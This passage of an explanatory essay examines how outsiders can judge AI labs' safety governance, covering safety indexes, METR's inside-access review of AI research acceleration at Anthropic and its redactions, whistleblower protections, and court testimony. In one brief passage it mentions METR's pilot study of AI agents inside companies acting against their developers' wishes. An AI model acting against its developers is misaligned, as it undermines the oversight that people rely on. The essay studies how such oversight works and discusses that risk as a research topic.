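No published study appears to measure how closely the AI Safety Index's experts agree. They differed over companies with little public evidence, such as DeepSeek and Mistral. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation there. Even on the yes-or-no questions in the White House commitments study, the two scorers disagreed roughly a quarter of the time, so agreement on letter grades for whole domains could well be lower.

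The ratings mostly agree on the order of the companies. The AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch have six companies in common and differ only on whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind comes second. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the institute that publishes the Index used AI Lab Watch's research list and drew on SaferAI's indicators and evidence for the Index's safety frameworks domain.

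The best evidence that companies respond to ratings comes from Stanford's index. AI21 Labs scored 25 in 2023 and gained 50 points in the next edition. Every company assessed in both editions disclosed new information, on average for 16.6 indicators. Most of it was about data workers, computing power and usage policies. The low scores may not have caused these disclosures, since the team had also begun asking companies for reports. Some of the improvement didn't last. AI21 Labs, for example, later stopped disclosing information about computing power and energy.

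There is less evidence that companies have changed their governance. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the latest AI Safety Index after publishing a more detailed framework, but the experts linked its change of attitude to new leadership. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and, for the first time, didn't answer the survey. No company appears to have said publicly that it gave its safety staff more power because of a low score.

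### What a good score says about a governance team

A good score is reasonable evidence that somebody at the company writes policies, keeps them up to date and answers outsiders' questions. Anthropic's B for governance, for example, is based partly on a detailed public policy for reporting breaches of its safety rules and on the absence of publicly known retaliation cases since mid-2025. Both are useful to an employee deciding whether to raise a concern.

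The grade is poor evidence of how many people do the work, how good their advice is, or whether they could prevail in a disagreement with the chief executive. A company with three excellent policy writers could outscore one whose much larger safety team publishes little. The scores also do not certify how safely individual models perform, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out. Finding out whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has ever refused a launch would require the company's internal records or interviews with people who were there.

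## Outside reviewers with access and employees who speak out

Some outsiders get to see a company's internal records. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined data at Anthropic and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A large speedup could lead to dangerous capabilities appearing faster than anyone can prepare for them.

Public documents alone could not have answered that question, because only people with inside access had the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models. From the released models, an outsider could argue that progress had jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this explanation does not fit the data once the unreleased models are included.

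### The terms of access

The value of a review depends on what the reviewer may see, who pays, who may edit the report and what the company may redact.

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training efficiency and computing power, headcounts, staff surveys, and documents about research that AI agents had done on their own. METR also held about 15 interviews, though these excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic refused a small number of requests for data. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

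Donors fund METR, which takes no payment from the companies it assesses. METR's *Updates* page reports about $71 million in new funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. However, Anthropic gave METR free tokens (the units in which companies meter AI use), most of which METR used for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

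METR still depends on companies for access, which they can refuse next time, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them. Even so, it seems willing to criticise them. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse to show much about the overall risk. To its credit, Anthropic gave METR access again three months later.

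METR alone decided on its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published text. In return, METR could tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on the redacted material. Otherwise, readers could not tell whether the published report was nearly complete or missing its main evidence.

METR had worked under similar terms earlier in the year for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside the companies act against their developers' wishes. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* describes what the four participating companies could see and approve.

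| Term | Pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Assessment of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Internal models, including their written reasoning, and non-public evidence | Internal data and documents, and about 15 interviews |
| Who paid | METR's donors | METR's donors |
| Who could edit the conclusions | Only METR | Only METR |
| What companies could keep out | Non-public evidence, but METR said it lost nothing important beyond what the report notes | Any non-public information, including most of the evidence METR found most informative |

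Secrecy also limits checks inside METR. METR (2026) said in February that its rules allow only the researchers directly involved to know about a company's unreleased models, and that they use codenames. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the Anthropic assessment, which left few colleagues who could have challenged their reading of the data.

### How much faster Anthropic is moving

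METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. Most staff who worked on it thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The team did not fully agree, and it was less sure what the speed-up meant for open-ended work, where results are harder to grade.

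The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

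METR got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The benchmarks alone are therefore compatible with anything from a slight speed-up to almost a tripling. METR prefers a figure near two partly because of evidence that the public can't see.

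METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, and thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. One researcher at Anthropic said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Staff did not agree on AI's share.

In informal polls on Slack, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait days for it to run, and many experiments fail.

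METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But it wasn't confident in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. This is a reason for caution about inside access in general, since a reviewer who had stopped earlier would have reached a different conclusion.

### What Anthropic redacted, and why

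METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The loss matters more because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same data might have reached a different conclusion. METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

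Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, gave the company's reasons for the redactions. He wrote that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought Anthropic had made the right decision.

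The safety argument for the redactions is reasonable, since competitors who learned which methods worked could speed up too. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and an outsider can't tell which ones the company would have made for safety alone.

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked for the full report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, again because the information could help other developers. Byrne (2026), in a letter with the same subject line, replied that day that this was a reason not to publish the material, but not to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

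Anthropic had already trusted METR's staff with the material, so Byrne has the better argument unless Anthropic doubts that the committee can keep it secret. White didn't raise that doubt in the letter.

### The August risk report

METR also compared the public and private versions of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

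That threshold is "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress", as quoted in *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a blog post about the risk report. According to Brinsa, the public version described the speed-up from AI as significant but below a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, with the true figure more likely to be lower than higher but plausibly above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

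The public sentence was therefore close to the private estimate but left out the uncertainty. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the likely measurement error, so Anthropic could not have known which side of the threshold it was on. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". An outsider could not have discovered this from the public version alone.

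Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, which applies if the company observes or expects enough acceleration. By relying on expected progress, Anthropic could accept that the threshold applied without conceding that its models had crossed it by July. It may also have been acting out of caution before the evidence was clear.

METR's estimates don't settle whether current models have crossed the threshold. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. Whether that crosses the threshold depends on whether the threshold counts the whole speed-up or only AI's share. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, read the policy and the assessment and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

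### Government testing institutes

A government institute could in principle see what Anthropic redacted without passing it to a competitor, because officials routinely handle secrets. The UK's AI Security Institute already works with Anthropic on the safety and security of its models. But the institute's work depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Byrne's committee has called for a separate regulator with legal power to require independent verification of companies' safety claims.

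At the end of November, the prime minister offered companies independent evaluation by the institute, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Companies can decline the offer.

The US equivalent receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. METR's new funding commitments are about seven times the US institute's annual funding, though donors may pay them over several years. With so little money, the US institute would struggle to both test companies' models and check their claims about their own research.

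### The "Right to Warn" letter

Employees know things that reviewers may not think to ask about. Former staff told Byrne's committee that commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and the risk of losing money can discourage people from raising concerns.

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, eleven of them from OpenAI, had made a similar complaint in June 2024 in an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees.

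The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct and many AI risks were not yet subject to any law. They asked companies to:

- stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and stop using vested equity to punish critics
- give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
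- let staff discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

Companies will find the last request the hardest to accept, because it would let employees decide when the other channels had failed. But without it, a company could keep a serious warning secret by responding slowly. OpenAI had already begun releasing former staff from its non-disparagement terms when the letter appeared.

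### What the companies' own policies offer

Anonymous reports of suspected breaches of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, except for complaints about the officer, which go to a board member. The board may hear of other reports later and in less detail. Under version 2.2 of the policy, from 2025, the officer had to update the board regularly on substantial cases and overall trends, so the officer had some discretion over which cases counted as substantial.

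NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* identifies McCandlish as the officer. Employees who think the company has broken its safety rules would therefore normally report their concern to one of its founders, who also approves its risk reports. A founder has the authority to act on a complaint, but an employee might reasonably prefer to take it to someone with less at stake.

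OpenAI's published Raising Concerns Policy covers suspected breaches of the law and company policies. It forbids retaliation, confirms that staff may go to government agencies, and gives them a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. The Preparedness Framework lets employees use the same route to report problems with how OpenAI applies it. A single policy for every kind of misconduct is simpler for staff to use, but OpenAI's is less specific than Anthropic's about who must receive a complaint about a safety decision.

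Google and Mistral say they have whistleblowing policies but have not published them. xAI and DeepSeek also appear to have no full public policy. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon publish general codes of conduct that include ways to complain, but these codes mainly cover matters such as fraud and harassment. Employees can read internal policies, so publication matters most to outsiders and to people deciding whether to take a job.

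### Legal protection

Company policies can change, and a company that retaliates against an employee is unlikely to investigate itself well. The table compares the main legal protections with the federal bill that deals most directly with AI whistleblowers.

| | California's SB 53 | EU law | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it protects | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former workers, contractors and job applicants | Current and former employees and contractors |
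| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law, certain serious dangers and security flaws |
| Who they can tell | The attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues with power to investigate | The company or the authorities, and the public in limited cases | Federal officials, Congress or the company |
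| Status | In force since January 2026 | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 | Not law |

Unlike most whistleblower laws, SB 53 protects people who report a danger even if nobody has broken the law. But it covers few people. An engineer who saw a dangerous test result by chance might not qualify, because assessing risks wasn't part of their job. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that engineer if they reported a suspected crime or breach of regulations.

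Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and update anyone who uses it every month on the investigation. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. In California, the board therefore has a legal right to hear about reports that a safety officer might have considered too minor to pass on.

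SB 53 doesn't protect employees who go to journalists. The EU's whistleblower directive does in some cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public faces an imminent danger. The European Commission's AI Office has run an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025. It is less clear how much EU law would help employees in San Francisco, where most of the relevant staff at OpenAI and Anthropic work.

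Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with support from both parties. It would let people who suffered retaliation complain to the Department of Labor and then, if the department took too long, go to court. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill, which will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### How much weight testimony can bear

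Former employees can usually describe their own work accurately but may know little about a decision that executives made in private. For example, a safety researcher knows whether the team got the computers it asked for, but may have heard only a rumour about why the chief executive said no.

Even senior insiders can pass on second-hand information. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, wrote the board a 52-page memo about Sam Altman's conduct before it dismissed Altman in 2023. In an October 2025 deposition in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever acknowledged that much of the material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked some of her claims with the other people involved.

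Selection bias is harder to correct for, because people who are unhappy with a company have more reason to speak, while those who still own its shares or want to work in the industry have reasons to keep quiet. Public complaints could therefore exaggerate a problem or show only a small part of it. Complaints from several people who left at different times and for different reasons are more informative than several from one group of friends.

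A critic's motive is easier to investigate. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the "Right to Warn" letter, had left OpenAI without signing its exit agreement, although he expected to lose equity that made up most of his family's wealth. This is strong evidence that he was sincere, but he could still be wrong about the risks. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief in Musk's case opposing the company's restructuring, and at least one of them had since joined Anthropic. When a critic works for a competitor, it makes sense to look for other evidence rather than ignore the claim.

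Anonymity lets people speak while they still work at a company, and their information is often more recent than a former employee's. Readers can't check an unnamed person's job or motives, but a journalist who knows their identity can, so an anonymous account in a careful newspaper is usually better evidence than an anonymous post.

The best corroboration comes from a source with different interests, or from a document written before the dispute began. Jan Leike's public complaint about computing power, for instance, supports what Fortune's unnamed sources said about OpenAI's 20% pledge. It does not support their stronger claim that the team never received anything close to its share.

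### Court records

A lawsuit can produce evidence without the company's consent. Each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, and a witness who lies risks prosecution. Emails and messages written at the time are particularly useful because their authors usually didn't expect outsiders to read them.

Some of the best public evidence on how OpenAI governs its models came from Musk's lawsuit over the company's structure and its obligations as a charity. Zico Kolter's account of his committee's requests for delays and Tasha McCauley's account of a poorly informed board both came from testimony in that case, not from an OpenAI publication.

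Both witnesses had reasons to describe their own actions favorably. Kolter chairs the committee whose effectiveness he was describing, and McCauley was defending a decision that had led to the loss of her board seat. Oaths and cross-examination discourage lying, but they do less to correct an honest witness's flattering view of their own work. Dated records of the committee's requests to management would be stronger evidence than Kolter's memory of them.

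Lawyers also choose their questions to win a case, so the transcript may not show which model the committee delayed, or why. Judges can seal trade secrets. News reports usually quote only the most dramatic parts of a deposition, so the surrounding pages are worth reading. A case may also take years to reach trial, and much of the testimony in Musk's suit concerned events from 2023 or earlier, when OpenAI had different directors and a different safety framework.
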